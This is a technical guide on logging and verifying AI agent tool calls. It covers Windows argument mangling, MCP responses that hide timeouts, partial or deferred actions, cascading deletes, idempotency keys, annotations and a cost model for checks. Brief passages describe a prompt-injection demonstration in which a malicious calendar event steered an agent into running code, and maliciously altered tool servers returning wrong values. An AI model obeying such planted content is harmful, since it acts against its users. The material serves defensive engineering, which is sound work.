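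The task instruction can also change before it reaches the agent. Yang and colleagues passed 46 benchmark instructions to Qwen Code on Windows as command-line arguments. The launcher cut 33 of them at the first line break and removed all the double quotes from three, and five were too long for `cmd.exe`. They did full agent runs on ten of the tasks, and every run that received its instruction as a command-line argument scored zero. When the instruction came from a file, 6 of 30 runs passed, close to the 7 of 30 on Linux. Before blaming an agent for ignoring part of a request, a reviewer should check that the harness delivered all of it.

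### Getting a command through unchanged

The shop can start by testing its own path with a program that prints the arguments it receives:

```python
# show_args.py
import json, sys
print(json.dumps(sys.argv[1:]))
```

The coding agent's harness then runs this command through its normal shell tool:

```bash
python show_args.py 'a "quoted" word' '' 'costs $40'
```

| Path | Expected output |
|---|---|
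| Bash, with the command as one argument | `["a \"quoted\" word", "", "costs $40"]` |
| Windows PowerShell 5.1 | `["a quoted word", "costs $40"]` |
| Inside a second shell's double quotes | `["a quoted word", "", "costs 0"]` |

PowerShell 5.1 drops the quotes and the empty argument, and the second shell changes the price. The shop should also test a value with paired backslashes, a multi-line program and a very long command, and repeat the test after each update to the harness or the shell.

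A tool that takes structured arguments, such as separate fields for the order number and amount, has no command line to misread. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, three of four models solved between 6 and 26 more of the 135 chained tasks with direct structured calls than through a shell that delivered every command intact. But in a small pilot by Li and colleagues, models passed 25 of 36 tasks with structured operations and 35 of 36 with ordinary shell commands. The most common error was copying the markers around the requested text into the result. Structured arguments suit a refund better than a file that must match character for character.

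The harness can write the command to a temporary script and ask the shell to run the script, so the wrapper contains only a file name. When Li and colleagues did this with all 448 stored commands, each had the same outcome as when it ran directly. Correctly escaping the command where it enters the second shell worked equally well.

Putting a command in a script file prevents only the changes that happen at the hops it skips. When a PowerShell 5.1 script starts Node.js, quotes are still lost between the two programs. In a benchmark, replaying calls through a temporary file detected all 20 failures at Claude Code's Bash wrapper but none of the 48 at the process interface.

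If the harness replaces a command with a script file before writing its log entry, the entry may contain only the name of a temporary file that no longer exists. The log should keep the original command and either the script's content or a reference to a stored copy. The harness should also check the original command against its permission rules, because a rule that blocks deletions won't match a script's file name.

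**A record of what arrived.** For important commands, the shop can log the arguments that the program received beside the ones the command specified. An invented entry for the Node.js call could be:

```json
{
  "event": "program_started",
  "call": "c-6107",
  "program": "node",
  "arguments_sent": ["-e", "console.log(\"test\")"],
  "arguments_received": ["-e", "console.log(test)"]
}
```

This gives a reviewer direct evidence that the software executed the call as written. It doesn't help the agent much. When Yang and colleagues returned both versions of the call to two models and named the hop that had changed it, the models did not solve significantly more tasks.

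Telling the model about the wrapper has mixed results. When Li and colleagues added a sentence describing the second shell, six of eight configurations recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points. But the adapted commands failed more often when the second shell was absent, so the description has to stay accurate. In Yang and colleagues' test on PowerShell, one model went from solving 50 tasks to 36 after reading such a description, because it began joining commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 rejects.

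Some calls cannot be sent safely by a given path, such as a multi-line command that has to go through `cmd.exe`. The harness should reject these calls and report what it did not run. The log then contains a visible error instead of a successful run of an empty program.

Yang and colleagues combine repair and refusal in a tool called IntAct, which puts commands into a form that the faulty hop can't alter. They tested it by replaying recorded actions from failed benchmark tasks with only the path repaired. This turned 137 of the 173 failures that involved a changed call into successes, but none of the 187 failures without one. That is strong evidence that the repair acted on the path rather than making the tasks easier.

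The order of repairs matters because one fault can hide another. On one PowerShell path, 69 tasks failed because of two faulty hops, the wrapper and the process interface. Repairing only the wrapper recovered 31 tasks, repairing only the process interface recovered none, and repairing both recovered all 69. The shop should therefore rerun its argument test after each repair.

The team has a commercial interest in these results, since a company's Windows desktop agent includes IntAct. In that product, 197 of 9,032 replayed program launches changed without IntAct and none changed with it. Li and colleagues' experiments independently support the basic mechanism and the value of script files, but they don't confirm how often calls change in everyday Windows use. The main evidence for that is still the 12.0 percent figure.

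The simplest way to protect the refund agent is still to give it no shell and keep `issue_refund` as a structured tool. But even a request that arrives unchanged can have an unexpected effect, and the tool's response may not show it.

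## When a tool's response does not show what happened

A tool's response is the tool server's own report of what it did, and the gateway can only copy that report. The Model Context Protocol specification sets rules for the report's form. If a tool declares an output schema, which lists the fields its results must have, the server must follow the schema and the client should check that it did. A result with `"status": "paid"` passes this check whether or not the payment provider has paid. *Callability Is Not Operability* points out that the protocol does not specify what evidence would establish that a requested change took place.

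*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* has a term for tools without this problem. It writes S for the system state before a call, S′ for the state after it and r for the response, and it defines a tool as atomic when

r ≡ (S → S′)

Agent frameworks typically assume that all tools are atomic, meaning that every call either visibly succeeds or visibly fails and the response accurately reports the change. Many tools aren't atomic. In each of the invented cases below, the gateway's log is an exact copy of the messages it forwarded, but a reader who trusted the response would still be wrong about the system state.

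### A timeout leaves the outcome unknown

Suppose order 1042 was for three lamps at 40 dollars each, and one arrived broken. The agent requests a refund, but the connection between the gateway and the tool server fails just after the payment provider pays the refund, so the agent tries again.

```text
10:15:02  started  c-5521  issue_refund  order 1042, 40 USD
10:15:32  ended    c-5521  timed_out, no response
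10:15:34  started  c-5522  issue_refund  order 1042, 40 USD
10:15:35  ended    c-5522  acknowledged, "Refund R-78 created for order 1042: 40.00 USD"
```

The payment provider holds two refunds:

| Refund | Order | Amount | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-77 | 1042 | 40 USD | 10:15:03 |
| R-78 | 1042 | 40 USD | 10:15:35 |

The customer has received 80 dollars, but the agent's summary reports one refund of 40. Comparing the summary with the log doesn't reveal the error, because R-78 supports the summary and the first call looks like a failure that the agent was right to retry. A limit on the refundable total would have stopped the second payment if the customer had bought only one lamp, but it doesn't protect larger orders.

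The missing response won't arrive later. Under the specification's timeout rules, a client that has waited too long should stop waiting, which over HTTP means closing the response stream. The server must treat this as a cancellation and send nothing more about the call. It should also stop work when practical, but here the money had already moved. Before July 2026, the protocol let a client reconnect and collect messages it had missed. The new revision removed that option and requires clients to send the call again as a new request. This is harmless for a search, but it pays an unprotected refund twice.

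A slow server can reduce timeouts by sending progress messages, because the client may restart its timeout timer when one arrives, up to a maximum wait.

A retry can also happen beyond the gateway. If the tool server times out waiting for the provider and repeats its request, the provider has two refunds, but the gateway's log contains only one call and one successful response.

*Callability Is Not Operability* describes two ways to handle an unclear response. The interface can give the agent evidence of what happened, such as a lookup of the order's refunds at the provider. Or it can make the same next step safe whatever happened, which is the purpose of an idempotency key.

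### How an idempotency key prevents the second refund

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as returned is idempotent, and issuing a refund normally isn't. An idempotency key is a value that identifies two requests as attempts at the same operation:

1. The sender creates the key before the first attempt and includes it in the request.
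2. The receiver searches its stored keys. If the key is new, the receiver does the work and stores the key with the result.
3. If the sender has to retry, it sends the same key.
4. The receiver finds the stored key and returns the earlier result without doing the work again.

With a key, the refund log would look like this:

```text
10:15:02  started  c-5521  issue_refund  order 1042, 40 USD, key 1042-lamp-1
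10:15:32  ended    c-5521  timed_out, no response
10:15:34  started  c-5522  issue_refund  order 1042, 40 USD, key 1042-lamp-1
10:15:35  ended    c-5522  acknowledged, "Refund R-77 created for order 1042: 40.00 USD"
```

The provider now has one refund, R-77, which it created at 10:15:03. The log should keep the key, since without it a reader can't tell a retry from a second refund.

The key can't be the `id` of the MCP request, because a retry must carry a new `id`. *Verified Tool Calls* calculates the key as a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the arguments and a "timestamp bucket", the period in which the call falls. This works for most retries but can fail in two ways. With ten-minute buckets, a call at 10:09:50 and its retry at 10:10:20 get different keys, so the customer receives two refunds. And if two lamps arrive broken and the agent refunds them separately within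 one bucket, both calls get the same key, so the customer receives 40 dollars instead of 80, although both responses report success.

| Source of the key | Retry after a timeout | Separate refund for a second lamp |
|---|---|---|
| A new random value for each request | Customer receives two refunds | Correct |
| The call ID on the model's request | One refund if the harness retries, two if the model emits a new call | Correct |
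| Hash of agent, action, arguments and period | One refund, unless a new period has begun | Customer receives nothing more within the same period |
| Order number and item | One refund | Correct |

For the shop, the order number and item make the best key. The tool server should derive the key from these two arguments, because a model that writes its own key may change it when it retries.

The key also has to reach the payment provider. If only the tool server stores keys, it could crash after the provider pays the refund but before saving the result, and the retry would pay it again. If the provider doesn't support keys, the shop can look for an existing refund before each retry, though two simultaneous retries could both find none.

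### An action completes in part

Some tools do several things in one call. Suppose the shop also has a `close_return` tool that refunds the customer, puts the item back into stock and sends a confirmation email.

```text
11:02:10  started  c-5610  close_return  order 1058, refund 40 USD, restock 1
11:02:14  ended    c-5610  rejected, is_error true, "Could not send email"
```

| Part of the action | State afterwards |
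|---|---|
| Refund | The provider has paid 40 USD |
| Stock | One more lamp in stock |
| Email | The mail server has sent nothing |

The response is accurate but incomplete. `isError` is a single flag for the whole call, so a value of `true` doesn't mean that nothing changed. An agent that repeats the call will refund the customer twice and add a nonexistent lamp to the stock. *Verified Tool Calls* warns of the opposite error, in which a service may return HTTP status 200 after applying only some of the changes. In one of the study's tasks, an agent has to record an invoice, and an interrupted write can leave a row that lacks required fields. A check that tests only whether the row exists would pass it.

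The shop can declare an output schema that requires one field for each part:

```json
"structuredContent": {
  "refund": "paid",
  "refund_id": "R-81",
  "restock": "done",
  "email": "failed"
}
```

These fields are still the server's own report, but a reader of the log can see which part to repeat. Splitting `close_return` into three tools would do much the same, but the model would then decide the order of the steps.

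### The tool accepts work that it has not finished

A response such as "Refund accepted" may mean only that the tool server has queued the request. If the provider rejects the refund five minutes later, an ordinary tool call cannot report it, because the response has already been sent. The log would show a successful call even though the customer never received the refund.

MCP's answer is an optional extension called Tasks. In Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server replies to a call with a task handle, an identifier that the client uses to ask for the result later:

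```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "task-90c1",
    "status": "working",
    "createdAt": "2026-10-05T10:15:03Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-10-05T10:15:03Z",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000
  }
}
```

Here the server's response gives a suggested polling interval of five seconds and a retention time of one hour for the task. The client declares that it supports Tasks, but the server decides for each call whether to use one, so the same tool may return a finished refund on one call and a task handle on another. A report that counts every error-free first response as a completed refund would wrongly include the calls that returned only a handle.

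The rest of the exchange might look like this in the gateway's log, leaving out the 71 polls in between, all of which found the task still working:

```text
10:15:02  tools/call  issue_refund, order 1042, 40 USD
10:15:03  response    resultType task, task-90c1, status working
10:15:08  tasks/get   task-90c1
10:15:08  response    resultType complete, status working
10:21:08  tasks/get   task-90c1
10:21:08  response    resultType complete, status completed, isError true, "Card account closed"
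```

The provider has no refund for order 1042, so an agent that wrote "Refund issued" at 10:15:03 was wrong. The extract's field names are easy to misread. `resultType` is "complete" even while the refund is still in progress, because it describes the reply to the poll. The status `completed` means the tool finished and returned a result, but that result can have `isError` set to true. The status `failed` is only for protocol errors, except that a server may also mark a task as failed once its time limit has passed. No single one of these fields is enough to tell whether the refund succeeded.

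The log therefore needs more than the first call and its reply:

| Message | Why the log needs it |
|---|---|
| The reply that contains the handle | It links the task ID to order 1042 and the amount |
| Replies to `tasks/get` | The last one holds the final result |
| `notifications/tasks` | The server can send the final result this way, so the client may never poll for it |
| `tasks/update` | It holds answers given partway through, such as a staff member's approval |
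| `tasks/cancel` and later status | The server acknowledges the request but doesn't have to stop the work |

A cancelled refund task may still end as `completed` if the work finished first. In an example from Vaswani's (2026) *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, the reply to a cancellation contains no status, and only a separate `tasks/get` request shows that the task has stopped. A client is allowed to stop checking once it has sent the cancellation, and if it does, the gateway never receives the outcome.

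The gateway also has to connect these messages to the refund. Requests about a task carry the task ID in the `Mcp-Name` header, where a tool call carries the tool's name, so a search for `issue_refund` won't find them. The shop should copy the task ID into the log entry for the original call. The protocol no longer has a method for listing tasks, so if the harness crashes and loses the ID, the gateway's log may be the only place to find it. Model Context Protocol's maintainers removed the method because, without sessions, a server can't safely decide which tasks a caller may see.

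*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) advises developers that a client can poll internally and return only the final result. The harness would then record one six-minute call, while the gateway would record 73 polls. The gateway can drop replies that repeat the previous status, provided it keeps every status change and the final result.

### The stored value is not yet visible

Many databases keep several copies of the same data and update the copies a little after the original. A program that reads from a copy may get the old value, a property known as eventual consistency. Suppose the agent checks its own work with a tool that reads from such a copy:

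```text
10:15:03  ended    c-5521  issue_refund  "Refund R-77 created for order 1042: 40.00 USD"
10:15:04  started  c-5522  list_refunds  order 1042
10:15:04  ended    c-5522  list_refunds  "No refunds for order 1042"
```

| Place | Refund R-77 visible from |
|---|---|
| Payment provider's main database | 10:15:03 |
| Copy that `list_refunds` reads | 10:15:09 |

Both responses report what their tools found, but together they suggest that the refund failed. An agent that believes the later one will refund the customer again, and a reviewer who reads the log afterward may conclude that the tool server returned a false response. The log can help if it records which copy of the data the answer came from and how recent that data was. For example, `list_refunds` could return "data as of 10:14:58", which would show that the lookup couldn't have included R-77.

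The Tasks extension partly guards against this by forbidding a server to return a task's handle before a request for that task would find it. The rule covers only the task's own record, so the refund itself can still be slow to appear.

An agent working from old data can also undo someone else's change. Suppose it reads a customer's record, a colleague then corrects the address, and the agent saves the whole record with a new phone number. The call succeeds and restores the old address, but the response doesn't show this. The tool can prevent this by requiring the version number that the agent read and rejecting the call if the record has changed since. MCP has no rule for this, so each tool's author decides whether to reject such a write.

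### What happened when a study injected these faults

*Verified Tool Calls* tested how much harm blind retries do. Its simulated tools could fail in four ways, each with a fixed probability:

| Injected fault | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the tool received the call | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Change not yet visible to readers | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Only part of the action completed | 3% | 10% | 15% |
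| Conflict with another change | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In one task, an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. In the baseline condition, the prompt told the agent to retry a failed call without checking anything and to leave out idempotency keys. In the other condition, when a result was unclear, a wrapper around the tools waited, queried the state, and repeated the call with the same key only if the change was absent. The agent did 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and condition, 300 in all, and the sequence of faults was the same in both conditions.

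| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
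| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Duplicates fell in all six settings. The reduction is described as significant in every setting in the study's summary, but two of the six p-values in the table are above the usual threshold of 0.05. Success improved significantly only for the customer task at the high fault level.

Success rates do not show much of the harm. In the baseline runs of the invoice task at the high fault level, 96 percent succeeded and 76 percent produced a duplicate, so at least 72 percent did both.

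A separate test, on the customer task at the medium level, compared the parts of the wrapper. The baseline succeeded in about 58 percent of runs and created duplicates in about 42 percent. An agent that checked the state but never retried succeeded in about 80 percent and created duplicates in about 20 percent. For the full wrapper, the figures were about 72 and 28 percent. The study treats the last two versions as comparable, and it's reasonable to conclude that the check produced most of the improvement. For a refund, the shop could let the agent check once and then pass unclear cases to a person.

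This is good evidence that retrying blindly is dangerous, but weaker evidence about how often real agents do it, since the baseline prompt instructed them to. The faults were also far more frequent than a healthy service would produce. Even with the wrapper, a fifth of runs at the high level contained a duplicate. The study doesn't identify the cause of these duplicates, but it lists outdated data in the check itself as a case where the wrapper can't help. Anyone who copies the published algorithm should also change its last step, because with one retry allowed, it returns "failure" without reading the retry's response.

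### The tool does more than its arguments say

A call can succeed completely and still change things that neither the request nor the response mentions.

```text
14:30:11  started  c-5702  delete_customer  customer 311
14:30:11  ended    c-5702  acknowledged, "1 customer deleted"
```

| Data | Change |
|---|---|
| Customers | 1 record deleted |
| Orders | 14 records deleted |
| Refund notes | 9 records deleted |
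| Outgoing email | 1 message, "Your account is closed" |

The cause is in the design of the database. Each order refers to a customer, and whoever created the table added a rule for what happens when that customer disappears:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders (
  id           text PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id  text REFERENCES customers (id) ON DELETE CASCADE
);
```

`ON DELETE CASCADE` makes the database delete a customer's orders along with the customer, and a similar rule on the refund notes deletes those too. The response can be accurate but misleading, because databases such as PostgreSQL count only the rows deleted from the table named in the command. The email came from a trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever a certain kind of change occurs. A postcondition check that tested only whether customer 311 was gone would pass.

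Notifications are the most common effect of this kind, and nobody can undo them. A comment on a support ticket may email everyone who follows the ticket. In the double refund, the provider may have sent the customer two messages before anyone noticed the mistake.

The log can miss much more than a few records. A Cursor user reported a case in which the logged command named one folder but the deletion spread across the drive, though the likely cause was a faulty path rather than a hidden rule. For its own tools, the shop can read the database's rules, run each tool once on a test copy, and compare every table before and after. It can then have each tool return the full counts, so that the log entry reads "1 customer, 14 orders and 9 refund notes deleted".

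### The arguments point to content outside the log

Some arguments name a thing without containing it. Suppose a maintenance agent runs a cleanup script every night:

```text
Mon 02:00  run_script  path "cleanup.sh"  exit code 0
Tue 02:00  run_script  path "cleanup.sh"  exit code 0
```

| Night | Content of the script | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Delete exports older than 30 days | 12 |
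| Tuesday | Delete exports older than 3 days | 4,310 |

An agent runs a script by its file path on Monday morning and again on Tuesday, and someone edits the script in between. The two log entries are identical. By Wednesday the file may have changed again, so the path may no longer lead to the version that ran on Tuesday. The same problem affects web addresses, saved database queries, email templates, and branch names such as `main` in a request to deploy code.

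The log should keep a hash of the script and a copy of each new version. The program that runs the script should calculate the hash from the bytes it executes. If the harness hashes the file a few seconds earlier, someone can change it before it runs.

Identifiers that stand for stored state can also hide what a call did, and the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes them more common. The MCP specification gives the example of a shopping server where `create_basket` returns an identifier and `add_item` fills the basket. If the server also had a `checkout` tool, its log entry might contain only `"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"`. A reader could work out the total from the earlier `add_item` calls, but only if the log has all of them and no one else changed the basket. The tool can solve this by returning the items and the price it charged.

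Outside content can also determine what an agent does next. Model Context Protocol's maintainers mention a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. A log of only the calendar call's arguments would omit the description that steered the agent. The log should also include the calendar's response and the code the agent then ran.

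### Tool annotations

MCP lets a server describe a tool's effects before anyone calls it. A tool's definition can include annotations, four of which are true-or-false hints about behavior. If a server leaves out a hint, clients should assume the riskier value.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Suitable value for `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | false |
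| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | true | Debatable |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | true only if the tool prevents duplicates |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | true | true |

These categories are coarse. According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol's C# library, a false `destructiveHint` means that the tool makes only additive updates. A developer could defend that value for a refund tool, because a refund adds a record and deletes nothing. A client that warned users only about destructive tools would then give no warning before a payment.

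All four annotations are hints, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The final text instead lets each client decide how far to rely on the hints.

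In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's maintainers said that annotations are most commonly used to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but show a warning before running a destructive one. A company can also use annotations in its own rules, for example to block tools that contact external systems once a session has read private data, as long as other evidence supports the annotations. Many servers ship without annotations, and most clients trust a server simply because it has been installed.

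The maintainers also say that annotations don't enforce anything, so a guarantee that a tool can't send data out has to come from network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. They point out that each annotation describes a single tool, while the danger often comes from a combination of tools. A tool that searches email is fairly safe by itself but much less safe when the agent can also use a tool that posts to any website. An interest group on annotations is considering whether responses should carry them too. An annotation on a response could describe what that particular call did, such as a deletion that also removed orders, but it would still come from the server.

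The shop should save the annotations with each version of a tool's definition, so that a reviewer of the log can see what the server had declared when the agent made the call. It shouldn't use an outside server's `readOnlyHint` to decide which calls to sample. If the courier's server wrongly labeled a tool that cancels deliveries as read-only, the shop would discard most of the entries for those cancellations.

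## Deciding which calls need a check of the system itself

A postcondition check takes a query, adds some delay and often requires an extra access right. The shop therefore needs to know which questions it can already answer from the log, and for which calls a mistake would be serious enough to justify checking the system as well.

### What a reviewer can settle from the log alone

| Question | Log entry for the refund on order 1042 |
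|---|---|
| What did the agent request? | `issue_refund`, order 1042, 40 USD |
| Under which account? | `support-agent-live`, for case 3308 |
| When? | Started at 10:15:02, ended at 10:15:03 |
| Did the rules permit it? | The gateway's decision to allow the call |
| What did the tool server tell the agent? | "Refund R-77 created for order 1042: 40.00 USD" |

These log entries are enough to settle many disputes. Compared with the customer's message and the agent's summary, they expose both the mistaken refund on order 1024 and the claim about a refund that the server had refused, without any query to the payment provider. The permission entry shows only that a rule allowed the call, and a rule that allows every refund under 100 dollars will also allow one on the wrong order.

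Even a complete log leaves other questions open:

- **Does the change still hold?** The customer's bank may reject the refund an hour later, or a colleague may cancel it.
- **How far did it reach?** A call that deletes one customer may also delete 14 orders.
- **Did it happen once?** The tool server may have repeated its request to the provider, beyond the gateway.

For some tools, existing logs are enough to observe what an action did, while others need new methods. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards agency's account of a workshop with about 140 experts, lists this difference as one way to classify agent tools.

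### Features that raise the need for a check

A call that only reads changes nothing, so the only thing to check is whether its answer was right. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by how easily someone could undo a call, and classed 333 of them (62.1 percent) as having no effect. A tool's name is weak evidence that it belongs in that class. A database query that begins with `SELECT` can call a function that changes data, and one browser tool for finding text on a page has an option that writes a file. A web search also sends its query to another company. When Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded attacks on agents, a rule that paused only at writes would have caught 18 of 29 attack actions. Catching the other 11 required treating a web request as a way for data to leave.

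The next consideration for calls that write is whether anyone can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi say exact restoration requires that someone saved the full earlier state, that the agent already has the right to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log that holds the old values meets only the first condition. Restoring can also do damage. In all eight cases in their file tests where someone else made an edit after the agent's, putting back a saved copy erased that later edit.

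*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies emails, public posts and deletions from a remote store as irreversible, and database transactions with rollback as reversible. An irreversible call raises the possible loss and limits what a later check can achieve. A check after an email is sent can stop the agent from sending it again but can't recall the first copy, so the recipient and attachments need checking before the call.

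Repeating some calls causes harm, as the double refund did. A server's hint that a tool is safe to repeat lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. According to *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026), a tool can be safe to repeat in isolation, yet recovery from a failure can still lose an update the tool had already acknowledged.

Some arguments, such as a script's path or a basket's identifier, don't show what the call will do. Shell commands have this problem and can also change before they reach the program, as Yang and colleagues found.

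When another company writes the tool server, the shop can't read its code or control when it changes. *ProbeID* (2026) tested what happens when a server's owner alters it after users have adopted it. Across 16 benchmark tasks, the altered servers returned wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the study could judge (6.3 percent), and 15 of the tasks received at least one wrong value. A measure of apparent task completion missed these errors. The alterations were deliberate, so the figure shows how much harm such a server can do but doesn't measure how common such alterations are.

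A call needs a check if its work finishes after the first response, because that response shows only that the server accepted the request. A call also needs a check if another action depends on it, because one mistake can lead to another. Suppose the agent issues a refund and then emails the customer that the money is on its way. Checking the refund before the email takes the same effort as checking it at the end of the day, and it prevents a false email if the refund failed.

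The table applies these features to eight common tools, assuming that outside companies run the search, email, deployment and ticket services.

| Tool | Writes | Hard to reverse | Repeating does harm | Opaque arguments | Outside server | Finishes later | Other actions depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Often |
| File write | Yes | If no copy exists | No | No | No | No | Often |
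| Shell command | Depends on the command | Depends | Depends | Yes | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Database update | Yes | If no one saved the old values | If it adds to a value | Sometimes | No | No | Often |
| Refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The provider behind it | Often | Sometimes |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attachments | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Deployment | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Branch names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
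| Ticket comment | Yes | Notifications only | Slightly | No | Yes | No | Rarely |

The entries are starting points, because a call's arguments can matter more than the tool it uses. For example, writing a draft to a private folder and overwriting the website's configuration are both file writes.

### Weighing the check against the loss

The shop can turn these features into a decision with four quantities:

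- *p* is the chance of an undetected mismatch, meaning that the system state differs from what the log suggests and the log gives no sign of it.
- *d* is the chance that the check finds the mismatch in time to prevent the loss.
- *L* is the loss if nobody finds it.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

Without a check, the average loss per call is *p* × *L*. With one, the shop pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average, from the mismatches that the check misses. The check is therefore worth its cost when

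*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With invented figures for two refunds, the result is:

| Loss *L* | *p* | *d* | *p* × *d* × *L* | Cost *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.9 cents | 2 cents | No check |
| 80 dollars | 0.005 | 0.9 | 36 cents | 2 cents | Check |

With the same figures, the break-even loss is 4.44 dollars.

If the provider pays the 40-dollar refund twice, the shop loses 40 dollars, but if it never pays, the shop loses the time it takes to answer an angry customer. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of an agent's actions by whether the environment offers a way to undo them, whether they affect anyone besides the user, and whether they give someone lasting access. The harm from lasting access is easy to underestimate. If an agent shares a customer database with the wrong person, the loss includes whatever that person does with it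 later, which the agent's log won't show.

*d* depends on what happens after the check. If a report of mismatched refunds goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, *d* is zero. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for checks that an agent makes before it acts. A check has no value unless it can change the next decision, however much uncertainty it removes. Their example is a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. For routine printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than an occasional mistake, but for an expensive item the agent should confirm it first.

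A check can also be too narrow. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a test passes if it doesn't cover the part of a file that an edit corrupted. In the *ProbeID* experiment, a gate that tested servers before use reduced the wrong values to 20 in 1,159 calls, and those 20 came from two tools whose test questions did not cover the altered behavior. Asking more of the same questions would not have helped. The shop can estimate *d* by planting errors in a test system, such as a refund of 40 cents instead of 40 dollars, and counting how many the check reports.

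The cost of a check, *c*, should include false alarms. If the check reads an old copy of the data once in 1,000 calls and each resulting false alarm costs 2 dollars in staff time, that adds 0.2 cents to the cost of every check. The cost is much higher if the agent responds to a false alarm by issuing another refund.

### Estimating the mismatch rate from past calls

The shop can measure *p* for each tool by auditing calls it has already made:

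1. Take all the calls to one tool that the log shows as successful. Calls with an error or no response are already visible as problems.
2. Draw a random sample. Choosing calls that customers complained about would make the rate look too high.
3. Find each call's effect in the system of record, and compare the order, the amount and the number of refunds.
4. Divide the number of mismatches by the size of the sample.

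This works for refunds because the payment provider keeps a dated record of each one, but a file may have changed several times since the call. For shell commands, the shop can use Yang and colleagues' witnesses, which detect when a command was changed but not when a correct command had unexpected effects. For tools that only read, *ProbeID* repeated each call with the same arguments on a trusted copy of the server.

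A clean sample doesn't mean that *p* is zero, as Baudin (2017) explains in a blog post about suppliers' parts. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely and then updates on the sample. The estimate is the number of mismatches plus one, divided by the sample size plus two. If the shop audits 200 refunds and finds no mismatch, the estimate is 1/202, or about 0.005.

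The estimate is still rough, because a true rate of 1.5 percent would produce a clean sample of 200 about one time in twenty. At that rate, checking the 2-dollar refund would save 2.7 cents on average and cost 2 cents, so the earlier decision to skip the check would be wrong. When a decision changes within the plausible range of *p*, the shop can audit more calls or run the check.

Checking a random tenth of all refunds is rarely the cheapest policy. If *p*, *d*, *L* and *c* are the same for every call in a group, a check is worth its cost either for all of them or for none. Factories have long used a similar rule for parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* attributes it to the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming and lists the conditions under which it holds. One is that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves. A refund agent usually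 has no such final test, so the shop has to count the full harm to the customer in *L*. Random sampling is still the right way to measure *p*, and the shop should repeat it whenever the tool server or the harness changes.

### Rare and severe losses

Because the cost rule uses averages, it can understate the risk of a rare but very large loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's `delete_customer` tool removes the wrong data in one call out of a million, at a cost of 20,000 dollars. With *d* at 0.9, a check would save an average of 1.8 cents per call, less than the 2 cents it costs, so by this rule the company would skip it. But if the company makes 100,000 such calls a year, it has nearly a 10 percent chance of the loss in any one year, and a small company may not survive it.

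Nobody could confirm the one-in-a-million figure either. Supporting it as strongly as 200 clean refunds support a rate below 1.5 percent would take about three million audited calls without a mismatch, so *p* is mostly a guess for the most severe losses.

In their work on agent memory, Wang and colleagues therefore let an action go ahead only if the average loss is below a limit and the chance of any loss above that limit is small. The shop can apply the same idea by requiring a check on every call that could cost more than, say, 5,000 dollars, whatever the average. Wang and colleagues also prove that when a check can be wrong, even a passing result doesn't justify the action if the potential loss is large enough. For a call like that, the agent should stop and hand the decision to a person.

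Mismatches also tend to come in groups. An average mismatch rate of 0.005 could mean that one refund in every 200 is wrong, or that on one day in 200 a faulty release makes every refund wrong. In the second case, checking the first refund of the bad day can prevent most of the loss. After each release, the shop should check the first few dozen calls to a tool, even if it normally relies on the log.

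### Logging alone or checking every write

Most tool calls don't threaten a loss like that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. This supports relying on logs alone for most calls, but a model made the classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether some of the actions were simulations. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version history makes many mistakes easy to undo. An agent that issues refunds will have a much higher share of irreversible calls, and Anthropic warns that the averages can hide riskier deployments.

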